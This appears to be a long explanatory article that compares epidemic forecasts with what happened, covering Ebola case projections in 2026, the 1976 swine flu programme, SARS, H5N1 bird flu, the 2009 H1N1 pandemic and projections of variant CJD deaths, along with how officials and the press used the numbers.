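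Mwenebitu and colleagues made a more formal set of projections, using government reports up to 14 July. They fitted curves to the running total of confirmed cases and extended them to 14 January 2027. The best-fitting standard curve was a Gompertz curve:

C(t) = K exp(−b exp(−rt))

C(t) is the number of cases by day t, and K is the ceiling that the total approaches. The number b sets how far below the ceiling the curve starts, and r sets how quickly it levels off. The fitted ceiling was about 3,500 cases, compared with about 2,400 for a logistic curve, the type Chowell's team had used for Liberia in 2014. For the third scenario, the team assumed cases would keep rising by 47.6 a day, the average for the first half of July.

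| Forecast | Target date | Projected confirmed cases | Outcome | Projected ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 1 September 2026 | 1,442 | about 6,300 | 0.23 |
| Metaculus | End of outbreak | 3,680 | 12,550 by 2 December | at most 0.29 |
| Mwenebitu and colleagues, logistic curve | 14 January 2027 | 2,435 | 12,550 by 2 December | at most 0.19 |
| Mwenebitu and colleagues, Gompertz curve | 14 January 2027 | 3,508 | 12,550 by 2 December | at most 0.28 |
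| Mwenebitu and colleagues, constant daily increase | 14 January 2027 | 10,839 | 12,550 by 2 December | at most 0.86 |

By 12 August, less than a month after the data ended, WHO had counted 4,665 cases. That already exceeded the upper limits of the 95 per cent ranges for both curves' six-month totals, 2,722 and 4,110. The count passed the highest scenario's total of 10,839 between 3 and 17 November, by which date WHO had reported more than 11,000 cases. Laboratories confirmed an average of about 74 cases a day between 14 July and 2 December.

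The curves failed because their formulas required growth to level off. Proportional growth had slowed in June and early July, so the fitted curves projected that the outbreak would end soon.

The study itself contained signs that its forecasts could be too low. When the team refitted the Gompertz curve to data from four earlier dates, all four predictions for 14 July were too low, by 6 to 27 per cent. A more flexible curve fitted the July data best once the team removed a restriction on its shape, and its ceiling was above 24,000. Curves that were almost the same up to July could therefore lead to a final total of 2,400 or ten times as many. Mwenebitu and colleagues acknowledged this and warned against treating their scenarios as upper limits. By the time their paper came out in October, the outbreak had long passed two of the three scenarios.

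A national total can also hide new local outbreaks, because cases may start to rise in one district as growth slows in another. The virus had reached 45 health zones (local health districts) by 14 July and 69 by December. But spread to new provinces explains only part of the error, because Ituri, where the outbreak began, accounted for about four-fifths of the cases confirmed between mid-July and 21 August.

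Better testing may explain some of the rest. Metaculus and Mwenebitu's team both projected confirmed cases, which rise when laboratories test more people, even if the virus isn't spreading faster. The estimates of hidden cases suggest that detection improved between June and August, but their ranges are too wide to show by how much.

### Spread abroad and the current trend

In its June review, ECDC also judged that there was only a remote chance of an infected traveller arriving in the European Union or its closest neighbours in the following two weeks. France detected an imported case one week later, on 24 June. A single case can't show that the probability was wrong, but the underlying model excluded health workers returning from the outbreak, who may have been among the travellers most at risk. Another group had ranked Rwanda, Tanzania and Kenya as the most likely destinations outside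 Congo and Uganda. Kenya had an imported case, and so did Nigeria, which was not among the three.

In September an expert group advising Africa CDC supported "cautious optimism" because cases and deaths had fallen in some places, according to allAfrica's *Ebola Response Shows Progress, but Outbreak Remains a Continental Emergency* (2026). Only about two weeks earlier, Kabasele and colleagues had described the outbreak as expanding out of control. The group was right that growth was no longer accelerating. New confirmed cases fell from about 80 a day at the end of August to about 65 a day in November, and 24 of the 69 affected health zones had gone more than three weeks without a case by early December.

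A steady 65 cases a day is still a large epidemic, and many patients are dying without reaching a treatment centre. Of the 512 deaths WHO recorded in the two weeks to 3 November, 335 happened in the community. If the November rate continues, confirmed cases will reach about 15,300 on 14 January 2027, when Mwenebitu and colleagues' curves end, and will pass West Africa's total of 28,616 in August 2027.

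## What happened after the warnings about influenza and SARS?

Health workers can stop Ebola by finding patients, because people rarely pass it on before they are ill. Influenza is much harder to stop because people often spread it before they feel sick or without ever feeling sick. Officials also remember the 1918 pandemic, so a new strain can alarm them after only a handful of cases.

The swine flu that alarmed the American government in 1976 never spread beyond one army camp. SARS killed 774 people before health workers stopped it in 2003. H5N1 bird flu has killed about 480 people since 2003 but does not spread easily between humans. A different swine flu caused a pandemic in 2009 that killed perhaps 284,000 people, far fewer than governments had planned for.

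### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, a training camp in New Jersey, began to fall ill with influenza. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. The CDC found that he and three others had caught a virus normally seen in pigs. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study that the health secretary Joseph Califano later commissioned, puts the eventual count at 13 sick men and up to 500 infected recruits. Investigators found no spread between people anywhere else in the world.

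The virus worried them because it had passed between people and resembled the one that scientists blamed for the pandemic of 1918. Almost nobody under 50 had antibodies against it. Many experts also believed that a pandemic was due. The influenza specialist Edwin Kilbourne had just argued in the *New York Times* that pandemics came every eleven years and that the next could be expected in 1979. He based this on three dates, 1946, 1957 and 1968.

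Over the following two weeks, officials described the danger in increasingly definite terms.

| Date in March 1976 | Who | Chance of a pandemic | Expected severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The CDC's vaccine advisers | Mostly 2 to 20 per cent, in private | Few expected a severe virus |
| 13 | David Sencer, the CDC's director, in a memo | "a strong possibility" | No estimate, but the memo cited the deaths of 1918 |
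| 15 | David Mathews, then health secretary, in a note to the budget director | Treated as certain | One million American deaths |
| 24 | President Gerald Ford, in public | "a very real possibility" | Unknown |

Mathews wrote that, according to projections, "this virus will kill one million Americans in 1976". Mathews, or whoever drafted the note, had doubled the roughly half a million American deaths of 1918 because the population had doubled since then; no model had produced the number. The calculation assumed that the virus would spread and be as deadly as in 1918, although the advisers thought antibiotics would prevent many deaths.

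Neustadt and Fineberg point out that if an adviser saw a 2 per cent chance that the virus would spread, and a 2 per cent chance that it would then be as severe as in 1918, the chance of both was one in 2,500. If the adviser's estimate was 20 per cent for each, the chance of both was one in 25.

*Fuss and Feathers* (2005), a sceptical Washington Examiner article about bird flu, quotes Mathews's forecast of a million deaths as a warning from "America's top health official". The forecast was very bad, but Mathews made it in an internal note. Ford told the public that "no one knows exactly how serious this threat could be" and asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone in the country.

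Nobody corrected the exaggeration, partly because the advisers never discussed their own estimates of the odds with one another. When Mathews asked about the probability, an official answered "unknown". Mathews took this to mean more than zero and thought no politician could later tell voters that the risk had seemed too small to act on. Ford asked a room of scientists whether anyone objected, and nobody spoke. One of them later regretted keeping quiet.

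Officials could have made the vaccine and stored it instead of planning to give it to everyone. Russell Alexander, one of the CDC's advisers, asked what evidence would make them do this, but got no answer. Sencer's staff had already rejected stockpiling because vaccinated people need about two weeks to develop immunity, and air travellers could spread the virus across the country in that time. Sencer's memo therefore combined making the vaccine and giving it to everyone into one decision, with a deadline two weeks away. Manufacturers needed to order eggs quickly, but officials did not have to decide in March whether to begin injections in the autumn.

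Vaccination started on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people. Officials suspended it on 16 December because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. Later studies estimated the risk at roughly one additional case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 cases in all. No pandemic occurred, and the recruit at Fort Dix was the only person known to have died in the outbreak.

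Sencer lost his job but continued to defend the programme. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) argues that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. It adds that in 1918 several months passed between an early outbreak at an army camp in Kansas and the widespread epidemics, so the lack of cases in March 1976 was not very reassuring. Sencer and Millar blame a member of Mathews's staff for bringing up the 1918 pandemic, which they say the CDC had deliberately played down. But Sencer's own memo mentioned that pandemic and its 450,000 American deaths in the second item of its list of facts.

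Sencer and Millar's argument about risk is more convincing than their account of the history. The 1918 virus killed more than 400 in every 100,000 Americans. Even counting each case of Guillain-Barré as a death, an effective vaccine would have been worth giving in advance if the chance of a similar pandemic was above about one in 400. The advisers' private odds implied a chance between one in 2,500 and one in 25, so in March the decision could reasonably have gone either way. By October, after months without signs of spread, the case for waiting was much stronger. Sencer and Millar themselves accept that the decision to begin vaccinating on the evidence from Fort Dix is open to serious question.

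Neustadt and Fineberg concluded that the specialists had been overconfident in "theories spun from meagre evidence", and that the government had committed itself to deciding more than it had to. They found no party politics behind the programme. Ford's advisers had told him that the programme could only hurt him in an election year.

### SARS, 2003

SARS gave much better grounds for alarm, because it had already reached several countries when WHO issued a global alert in March 2003. WHO's head, Gro Harlem Brundtland, called it a worldwide health threat. According to the Washington Examiner, CNN predicted that SARS would overwhelm the American health system, but nobody in the United States died of it. WHO announced in July that SARS had been contained, after about 8,100 cases and 774 deaths worldwide. Only a few more cases followed, several of them from laboratory accidents.

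Two groups of modellers estimated that spring that each patient would infect about three others if nobody tried to stop the virus. At that rate, under the simplest epidemic model, about 94 per cent of people eventually become infected. Almost 10 per cent of the patients in the final count had died. In a world of 6.3 billion people, those figures give nearly 600 million deaths. This projection assumes that nobody takes precautions, which was never likely, but it shows why a virus with a few thousand known cases could frighten epidemiologists.

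In *Pushing aside those merchants of gloom*, Orent describes SARS as a sluggish virus that spread mostly in hospitals. Hospitals were important sites of spread, and about a fifth of patients were health workers. But the virus was sluggish partly because hospitals isolated patients, health officials traced and quarantined their contacts, and people in affected cities avoided crowds.

Isolation worked because people with SARS were most infectious well after their symptoms began. In 2004 the epidemiologist Christophe Fraser and his colleagues showed how much this timing matters. A simplified version of their argument is:

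Re = R0 × [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)]

Here θ is the share of infections that would occur before symptoms or without them, and ε is the share of patients whom health workers isolate as soon as they fall ill. Isolation can prevent only the infections that would have occurred after symptoms began.

Fraser's team estimated that θ was below 11 per cent for SARS and between 30 and 50 per cent for influenza. If R0 is 3, health workers isolate 80 per cent of patients and θ is 10 per cent, Re falls to 0.84 and the outbreak shrinks. If θ is 40 per cent instead, Re is 1.56 and the outbreak keeps growing. Even isolating every patient would then only reduce Re to 1.2.

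It often took several days to isolate a patient with SARS. This delay did less harm than it would have with influenza, because the amount of virus in SARS patients' airways peaked around the tenth day of illness. Most people who caught SARS also became ill enough to seek care, so few cases went undetected.

The public health measures were therefore a major reason for the low death toll, but they succeeded because the virus had a weakness that made it easier to contain. Nobody knew this when WHO issued its alert. The outcome does not show that the alert was mistaken, or that the same measures would stop the next respiratory virus.

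### Bird flu since 1997

The H5N1 bird flu virus emerged in southern China in 1996, according to Our World in Data's *H5N1 influenza* (2025), and infected 18 people in Hong Kong the following year. Six of them died. The government slaughtered all the territory's chickens and the human cases stopped, but the virus survived elsewhere. Between late 2003 and November 2005, another 125 people in south-east Asia caught it, and 64 of them died.

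Most people infected with H5N1 bird flu had caught it from birds. Scientists feared that the virus would mutate, or exchange genes with a human influenza virus, and begin to spread easily between people. In September 2005 the United Nations appointed David Nabarro, a British doctor, to coordinate its work on the threat. Nabarro told reporters that he could not predict how many people a pandemic would kill, but that the number could be anywhere from 5 to 150 million.

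The next day a WHO spokesman gave the organisation's own figure of 2 to 7.4 million deaths. WHO said this was a relatively conservative estimate for planning, based on the mild pandemic of 1957, and that a virus like the 1918 one would kill many more.

The two ranges differed mainly in which past pandemics they covered. Nabarro's low figure of 5 million deaths was 0.08 per cent of the 2005 world population of about 6.5 billion, close to the share who died in the 1957 pandemic. His high figure of 150 million was 2.3 per cent, within the estimates for 1918. There was no evidence about how deadly H5N1 would be if it adapted to humans, so neither range was based on any.

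Reporters generally preferred the higher figures. A Reuters headline read "Flu Pandemic Could Kill 150 Million, U.N. Warns", and the Washington Examiner complained that the press had reported only the upper end of a leaked American estimate of 200,000 to 1.9 million deaths. The epidemiologist Michael Osterholm estimated 180 to 360 million deaths worldwide by scaling high estimates of the 1918 death toll to the modern population. Irwin Redlener, who directed a disaster centre at Columbia University, said on ABC television that a billion people could die. He later explained that he had meant a billion could fall ill, but ABC had already used the number in the programme's introduction.

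Robert Webster, one of the world's leading experts on bird flu, told ABC News in 2006 that half the population could die, adding, "I think we have to face that possibility." This worst case seems to come from the share of known patients who had died. At that rate, half the population would die only if everyone caught the virus. If a third of people caught it, as in a bad influenza pandemic, and half of them died, a sixth of the population would die, which would still be a catastrophe without precedent in modern history.

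The fatality rate was also doubtful, because doctors mostly tested people who were seriously ill. WHO's *Cumulative number of confirmed human cases for avian influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) shows how much the rate has varied.

| Period | Confirmed cases | Deaths | Deaths as share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–09 | 468 | 282 | 60% |
| 2010–14 | 233 | 125 | 54% |
| 2015–19 | 160 | 48 | 30% |
| 2020–24 | 102 | 10 | 10% |
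| 2025 to March 2026 | 34 | 13 | 38% |

Americans made up 68 of the 102 cases in 2020–24, and only one of them died. Most were farm workers with mild illness, whom doctors might never have tested in an earlier outbreak. Strains of the virus may also differ in severity, so wider testing probably doesn't fully explain the low death rate.

### H5N1 in 2026

By 7 October 2026, WHO had counted 1,005 human cases of avian flu and 479 deaths in 25 countries since January 2003, according to Avian Flu Diary's *WHO* (2026). Health authorities have since reported at least six more cases, five in the United States and one in a man who crossed into China from Vietnam with mild symptoms.

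One of the five Americans, a dairy worker in Washington State with other health problems, died on 1 November. It was the first reported death linked to infected dairy cattle, according to WHO's *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026). According to the European assessment in Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026), the United States had recorded 76 human cases of H5 bird flu since April 2024, including 46 that involved exposure to dairy cattle and 24 that involved exposure to poultry farms or culling. CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Update* (2026) reports that investigators have found no spread between people in the country. All these agencies still rate the risk to the general public as low.

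The virus is far more widespread in animals than it was when Nabarro spoke. The World Organisation for Animal Health's *High Pathogenicity Avian Influenza (HPAI) Situation Report 88* (2026) counts 7,860 outbreaks of severe bird flu in wild birds in the year to September 2026, up from 1,927 the year before. H5N1 has also recently reached Australia and New Zealand, according to WHO's *Asia-Pacific regional influenza network sharpens focus on avian influenza preparedness* (2026).

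One reason H5N1 has not caused a pandemic, according to Orent, is that it attaches to cells deep in the human lungs, so infected people do not easily cough it out. This is a less reliable guide to the future, because the virus could change. In 2012 two laboratories reported that a small number of genetic changes could allow H5 viruses to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study human influenza. Nobody knows how likely those changes are in nature, or whether they would have the same effect in people.

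Orent also wrote in 2014 that predictions of lethal pandemics since 1976 had "always been wrong". Less than six years later, COVID-19 began to spread around the world. Orent was wrong to treat the earlier failed predictions as evidence that a severe pandemic would not happen.

Nabarro's warning about H5N1 cannot yet be checked. His range was for the number of deaths if the virus caused a pandemic, and it has not caused one.

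The years without a pandemic are, however, evidence against claims that one was likely soon. If the chance had been 10 per cent a year since 2005, the probability of getting through 21 years without a pandemic would have been 0.9^21, or about 11 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, it would have been 65 per cent. The record is therefore only weak evidence against a small yearly risk, but much stronger evidence against a large one.

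Webster made a claim of the second kind in the same 2006 interview, when he put the odds of the virus becoming able to spread between humans at about even. He gave no deadline, so if he meant eventually, nobody can judge the forecast yet. If he meant within a year or two, he was probably far too pessimistic, although one outcome can't refute a 50 per cent forecast.

Some experts argued that a pandemic was imminent because the world was overdue for one. Anthony Fauci, who headed the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, said in 2005 that there had been three influenza pandemics in the twentieth century and none for 37 years. But the gaps between those three were 39 and 11 years, too irregular to predict when the next would come. The next influenza pandemic came in 2009, caused by a different virus from the one experts had been warning about.

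### Swine flu, 2009

In April 2009 laboratories identified a new H1N1 virus in patients in California and Mexico. It spread quickly, and on 11 June WHO declared a pandemic. Fraser and his colleagues estimated from early data on the Mexican outbreak that about 0.4 per cent of infected people were dying, which would have made the virus comparable in severity to the 1957 pandemic virus.

In July the British government published a reasonable worst case for planning, in which 30 per cent of the population would fall ill and 0.35 per cent of those patients would die. In a population of 61 million, that meant about 65,000 deaths. The government lowered the figure to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October, as doctors learned how many mild cases there had been. In August a council of scientists advising President Barack Obama described a plausible scenario with 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths,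 but said this was not a prediction.

| Planning scenario | Deaths in the scenario | Deaths recorded or estimated | Scenario ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, August 2009 | 30,000–90,000 | about 12,500 (estimate) | 2.4–7.2 |
| Britain, July 2009 | 65,000 | 457 (recorded) | 142 |
| Britain, September 2009 | 19,000 | 457 (recorded) | 42 |
| Britain, October 2009 | 1,000 | 457 (recorded) | 2.2 |

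The British ratios are somewhat too large, because the count of 457 includes only deaths that doctors connected with the virus. The CDC's American figure is an estimate of all deaths from the pandemic in its first year. The British figure of 65,000 was a worst case, but officials reduced it by 98 per cent in three months, so it was a poor guide to the likely scale of the epidemic.

The American council was nearly right about how many people would fall ill, but it overestimated how deadly the illness would be. Its scenario had 60 to 120 million patients, and the CDC later estimated about 61 million. The CDC's figures imply that about one patient in 5,000 died (0.02 per cent), roughly a twentieth of Fraser's early estimate. As with H5N1, the early counts had missed many mild cases. Many older people also turned out to have some immunity from related viruses that had circulated before 1957.

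Laboratories around the world confirmed about 18,500 deaths. In 2012 Fatimah Dawood of the CDC and her colleagues estimated that about 284,000 people had died in the first year, with a range of 151,700 to 575,400. They multiplied the share of people who fell ill by the share of patients who died, then adjusted for the higher risk of death from respiratory disease in poorer countries. Another team used death records and statistical models to estimate 123,000 to 203,000 deaths from respiratory illness in the last nine months of 2009. Both results suggest that laboratories missed around nine in ten deaths.

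Even the higher estimate is about 0.004 per cent of the world's population, a small fraction of the share who died in 1968. But Dawood's team estimated that 80 per cent of the dead were under 65, whereas ordinary influenza mostly kills the elderly, so more years of life were lost per death.

If Nabarro and WHO were describing an H5N1 pandemic in 2005, their forecasts can't be judged yet. If they were describing the next influenza pandemic, whatever virus caused it, that pandemic came in 2009 and both ranges were too high. Dawood's best estimate of the deaths is a seventh of WHO's minimum and less than a seventeenth of Nabarro's. Both had bird flu in mind, but WHO's range was meant for general planning and did not depend on the properties of H5N1.

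### Was it a false pandemic?

By the winter many governments had far more vaccine than they could use. France had ordered 94 million doses but vaccinated fewer than 6 million people. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor who chaired the health committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, accused drug companies of influencing WHO to declare a "false pandemic". In June 2010 the *British Medical Journal* reported that experts who helped write WHO's earlier guidance on influenza drugs had received money from the manufacturers. WHO had also kept secret who sat on the committee that advised it on the declaration, which made the accusation harder to answer.

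Critics also said that WHO had changed its definition of a pandemic to fit the virus. Until May 2009, a page on its website described a pandemic as causing enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses. WHO then removed those words. Two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, argued that WHO had dropped the requirements that a pandemic cause severe disease and involve a completely new virus. In a newspaper article quoted by Inside Story, they wrote that "almost immediately, as luck had it, a virus appeared" that fitted only the new definition. They blamed WHO's rigid adherence to its existing plans, not a conspiracy.

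WHO asked an independent committee, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, to review its conduct. Fineberg had written the study of the 1976 programme with Neustadt. In 2011 the committee reported no evidence of wrongdoing or of commercial influence on the declaration. WHO's formal criteria were based on how far a virus had spread, not how many people it killed, and officials had begun to revise them in 2007, long before the virus appeared. The description on the website had never been part of those criteria.

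The virus had caused outbreaks on several continents, so it met the definition of a pandemic that WHO used, which answers the accusation of fraud. But Schabas and Rau had identified a real problem. Governments had written their plans for a much deadlier virus, and some vaccine contracts took effect automatically when WHO declared a pandemic, however mild.

Fineberg's committee criticised WHO on similar grounds. It found the pandemic phase system needlessly complex and said WHO should have measured severity separately from spread. It also thought WHO had invited suspicion by changing its website without an explanation. Despite the mild outcome, the committee warned that the world was poorly prepared for a severe pandemic.

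## How many people were expected to die of mad cow disease?

In 2000, British epidemiologists estimated that the human form of mad cow disease would kill between 63 and 136,000 people. Earlier warnings had reached half a million or more. The range was so wide because the disease takes about twelve years to appear, so forecasters could not soon learn how bad the epidemic was, as they can with influenza, which makes people ill within days.

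Variant CJD has killed 178 people in Britain. The National CJD Research & Surveillance Unit (2025) in Edinburgh, which keeps the official count, listed 123 confirmed and 55 probable deaths as of 10 February 2025, and no living patients. The last British patient died in 2016. The unit's *Variant CJD Cases Worldwide* (2022) lists 233 cases in twelve countries, with France second at 29.

### A disease with an unknown delay

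Vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in British cattle in November 1986. It spread because cattle ate feed made partly from the remains of other animals. The infectious agent is a prion, a misfolded protein that makes normal copies of the same protein misfold too. Prions slowly accumulate until they destroy the brain. The disease is always fatal because the immune system does not react to prions and no treatment stops them.

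People caught the human form, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), mainly by eating beef products that contained infected tissue. Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues (2002) estimated in *The transmission dynamics of BSE and vCJD* that the British had eaten about 750,000 infected cattle. The animals had looked healthy because BSE took about five years to produce symptoms, and most cattle were slaughtered at two to two and a half years old.

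The first predictions to fail were assurances that BSE was unlikely to infect people. One government scientist compared the chance to being struck by lightning, according to Times Higher Education's *CJD and the doomsday scenario* (1998). The government banned the cattle feed suspected of spreading BSE in 1988 and the riskiest organs from human food in 1989, but kept telling the public that beef was probably safe. In March 1996, ministers announced that ten people aged 18 to 41 had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, probably from beef.

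Nobody knew whether these were typical patients or the first few of a huge number. Kuru, a prion disease spread by funeral cannibalism in Papua New Guinea, showed how long the delay between infection and death could be. The practice ended in the 1950s, but the most recent victim died in 2009, according to Prospect magazine.

John Pattison, who chaired the government's advisory committee on BSE, suggested a worst-case figure of 500,000 in September 1996. *Rational Assessment of Risk Predictions*, Newby and Thomas's 2002 submission to Parliament, treats this as the number of victims, but Green Left's *Mad cow disease* reported it as the number of people who might already be incubating the disease. Green Left also reported that the microbiologist Stephen Dealler thought two million people could die in the worst case.

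In January 1997 the statistician Simon Cousens and his colleagues published a projection based on 14 cases. Cousens told reporters that those cases ruled out the most catastrophic scenarios but that thousands more were still possible, according to Leff. About a year later, when 23 people had died, Pattison said the total would probably be small. He said it would be 100 to 200 if the average incubation period was about 10 years, but could reach 80,000 if the average was 25 years (Farmers Weekly's *nvCJD fears overstated*).

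### How 23 deaths could mean 173 or 187,000

These estimates came from back-calculation, a method statisticians had developed for AIDS. It had worked well for BSE in cattle because experiments had shown roughly how long the animals took to fall ill, but researchers had to guess the incubation period in humans.

A simplified example shows why that mattered so much. Suppose all the victims caught the disease at the end of 1989, near the peak of exposure, and the time from infection to death follows a bell curve. Then:

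eventual deaths = deaths so far ÷ share of victims who would have died by now

By the end of 1997, eight years after infection, 23 people had died. If victims live for an average of 12 years after infection, with a standard deviation of 3.6 years, 13.3 per cent of them die within eight years, so the eventual toll would be 23 ÷ 0.133, or 173. If they live for an average of 30 years, with a standard deviation of 6, about one in 8,000 dies within eight years, and the toll would be about 187,000. The table also includes an average of 20 years, with a standard deviation of 5.

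| Total deaths by end of | Recorded | 12-year average | 20-year average | 30-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 13 | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| 1997 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 1998 | 41 | 35 | 39 | 44 |
| 1999 | 56 | 50 | 64 | 80 |
| 2000 | 84 | 67 | 101 | 144 |
| 2001 | 104 | 86 | 154 | 253 |
| 2002 | 121 | 105 | 227 | 431 |
| Eventually | 178 | 173 | 2,800 | 187,000 |

At the end of 1997, nobody could have chosen between the three curves. By 2002, the 30-year curve was far too high. Reducing its eventual toll to about 53,000 would make it match the 121 deaths by 2002, but it would then give only six deaths by 1997, when 23 people had died. It would also keep rising until 2019, whereas yearly deaths in Britain fell from 28 in 2000 to 20 in 2001 and 17 in 2002.

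The example ignores people who die of something else first. This matters a great deal when incubation periods are long, because a person infected at 50 who would develop vCJD 60 years later will almost certainly die before then.

### The published ranges

A group at Oxford, later at Imperial College London, produced the widest ranges of predicted deaths. Its members included Azra Ghani, Neil Ferguson, Christl Donnelly and Roy Anderson, who had also co-written the 1988 paper on whether AIDS would shrink African populations. The group's model also accounted for the victims' ages, the number of infected cattle eaten each year and the effect of the controls on meat. The researchers ran it with millions of combinations of assumptions and kept those that fitted the deaths up to then.

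All their forecasts covered only the 40 per cent of people with the genetic type found in every patient tested by then. The last column of the table therefore leaves out three people who caught vCJD from blood transfusions and one with a different genetic type.

| Deaths used in the forecast | What the group projected | Lower limit | Best estimate | Upper limit | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
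| To end of 1997 | All cases to 2040 | very few | none given | over 1 million | about 174 |
| To end of 1999 | All cases | 63 | none given | 136,000 | about 174 |
| To end of 2000 | Deaths from 2001 to 2080 | 50 | 100–1,000 | 50,000 | about 90 |
| To end of 2002 | Deaths from 2003 to 2080 | 9 | 40 | 540 | about 53 |

The range of 63 to 136,000 appeared in *Nature* in August 2000. The journal's press release, reproduced in HUM-MOLGEN's *A Modelling Study on Variant Creutzfeld-Jacob Disease Mortality* (2000), said there would be more than 6,000 cases only if the average incubation period was about as long as a human life. According to Newby and Thomas, the group's maximum for an incubation period of 30 years was below 2,900, a hundredth of what it had been a year earlier.

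*CJD toll likely to be lower* (Farmers Weekly, 2000) reported in January 2000 that the Oxford scientists had calculated that one more year without an increase in cases would cut the maximum predicted death toll to 14,000. Instead, yearly deaths rose from 15 to 28. That November, the government's worst case was 250,000 deaths, according to *British government warns variant CJD deaths may rise to 250,000* (Hyland, World Socialist Web Site, 2000).

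In *Estimating the human health risk from possible BSE infection* (2002), Ferguson, Ghani and colleagues estimated that infected beef would cause 50 to 50,000 future deaths. Their best estimates were mostly between 100 and 1,000, but they noted that the model fitted almost equally well with any total below 10,000. The upper limit was lower than before largely because they had changed their statistical methods.

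The later reductions came from data on deaths. Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues explained in *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK* (2003) that one more year of data lowered the upper limit to about 7,000, and another year's data lowered it to 540. Deaths were falling and the victims were still young, whereas their average age should have risen if older people had simply been taking longer to fall ill. The best estimate of 40 more deaths was close to the 53 that followed.

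Every outcome in the table is within the projected range, but the 1999 and 2000 ranges were so wide that this is little evidence of their accuracy. The highest figure was more than 2,000 times the lowest in the 1999 range and 1,000 times the lowest in the 2000 range, so nobody could have used either to decide how many hospital beds to provide.

Other forecasts were more precise and more accurate. Alain-Jacques Valleron and his colleagues assumed that children under 15 were the most susceptible and estimated an incubation period of about 17 years. In 2001 they concluded that the epidemic had peaked and predicted that it would kill about 205 people, and almost certainly no more than 403 (Innovations Report's *BSE’s epidemic proportions*).

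Newby and Thomas, two risk specialists at City University in London, had predicted roughly 100 to 130 deaths since 1996. They were far closer than the official advisers, but partly because they wrongly thought victims died about seven years after infection. They therefore expected the epidemic to be nearly over by October 2002. Doctors had identified 127 cases by then, and the pair's central forecast allowed for only three more, but there were 51.

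Ghani's group could probably have ruled out the largest epidemics earlier by relying more on other prion diseases. The average incubation was 9 to 10 years in people who caught Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease from contaminated growth hormone, and 10 to 13 years for kuru. The group had reason to be cautious about this comparison, because prions usually take longer to cause disease after crossing from one species to another. But the largest epidemics would have required an average of 60 years or more, several times longer than for either disease.

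### The sheep scenario

Sheep had eaten some of the same feed as cattle, and laboratory experiments had shown that they could catch BSE. Researchers had found no BSE in the brains of 180 sheep with scrapie, a similar disease, but the sample was too small to rule out BSE in sheep. Ferguson's team therefore calculated what would happen if some sheep had been infected.

They considered scenarios in which BSE died out in sheep, persisted within individual flocks, or spread both within and between flocks. For the last and worst of these, they estimated 20 to 70,000 future human deaths if infected sheep were as infectious as cattle, and 110 to 150,000 if the sheep were ten times as infectious.

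Ferguson said the team was "not trying to evaluate the probability that BSE has entered the sheep flock", according to Innovations Report's *BSE in sheep*. Robert May, a former government chief scientist who co-wrote the AIDS paper with Anderson, warned in *Nature* with two colleagues that the parameters in such models were "no more than illustrative guesses". Nobody has confirmed a natural case of BSE in a British sheep, so the sheep projection can't be checked against what happened.

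### Silent carriers and genetic types

Far more people may carry the prions than have died of them. Pathologists can detect abnormal prion protein in appendixes removed for other reasons. An early survey found one positive sample among 8,318, and including it raised the 2003 forecast from 40 future deaths to 100, with a range of 10 to 2,600. Later surveys found about one positive sample in every 2,000 to 4,000. In a population of 60 million, that would mean 15,000 to 30,000 carriers.

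Ghani suggested that many infected people never become ill (FoodNavigator, *Risk of vCJD epidemic small*, 2005). Some of the positive samples may also be unrelated to mad cow disease. Pathologists found abnormal protein in appendixes removed before 1980, and in people born after 1996, when strict controls on meat were in place (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK*, 2025).

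The other uncertainty is genetic. Everyone has two copies of the gene for the prion protein, and at one position each copy specifies either methionine (M) or valine (V). About 40 per cent of people with European ancestry are MM, roughly half are MV and the rest are VV. All but one of the genetically tested patients with a definite diagnosis were MM. The exception, an MV patient, died in 2016, more than 25 years after the likely infection. No VV patient is known, although *Estimation of the Exposure of the UK Population* reports that abnormal protein was more common in VV appendixes than in MM ones.

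The MV patient could have been the first case in a second wave among people whose genes delay the disease. Garske and Ghani (2010), in *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic*, had already modelled such a wave, including infections through donated blood. Their median forecast was 390 more cases, with a range of 84 to 3,000. Seven British patients have died since. No transfusion is known to have transmitted the disease since 1999, when Britain began removing white cells from all donated blood.

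Roberts and colleagues now put the chance of no further British cases at 48 per cent, and forecast 2.7 more cases on average. Their pessimistic scenario has 65 more cases, but it implies five or six between 2024 and 2026, and none had appeared by September 2025. Doctors might miss a few cases, because the MV patient's illness resembled the ordinary form of the disease and the share of suspected cases that are autopsied has fallen from 70–80 per cent to below 10 per cent.

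### How newspapers and critics used the numbers

When the sheep study came out in January 2002, the *Daily Express* ran the headline "BSE could kill 150,000 of us", according to Farmers Weekly's *Papers predict CJD deaths from lamb*. The *Guardian* gave both ends of the range. The Food Standards Agency, which had funded the study, said the risk was theoretical and did not advise anyone to stop eating lamb (Davies 2002, *Food agency cools sheep BSE fears*). A few months earlier, the trade magazine Infection Control Today had presented the older upper limit as a best guess. Its article *New Study `Optimistically' Estimates vCJD Death Toll* said that one group of epidemiologists had "estimated the death toll closer to 136,000".

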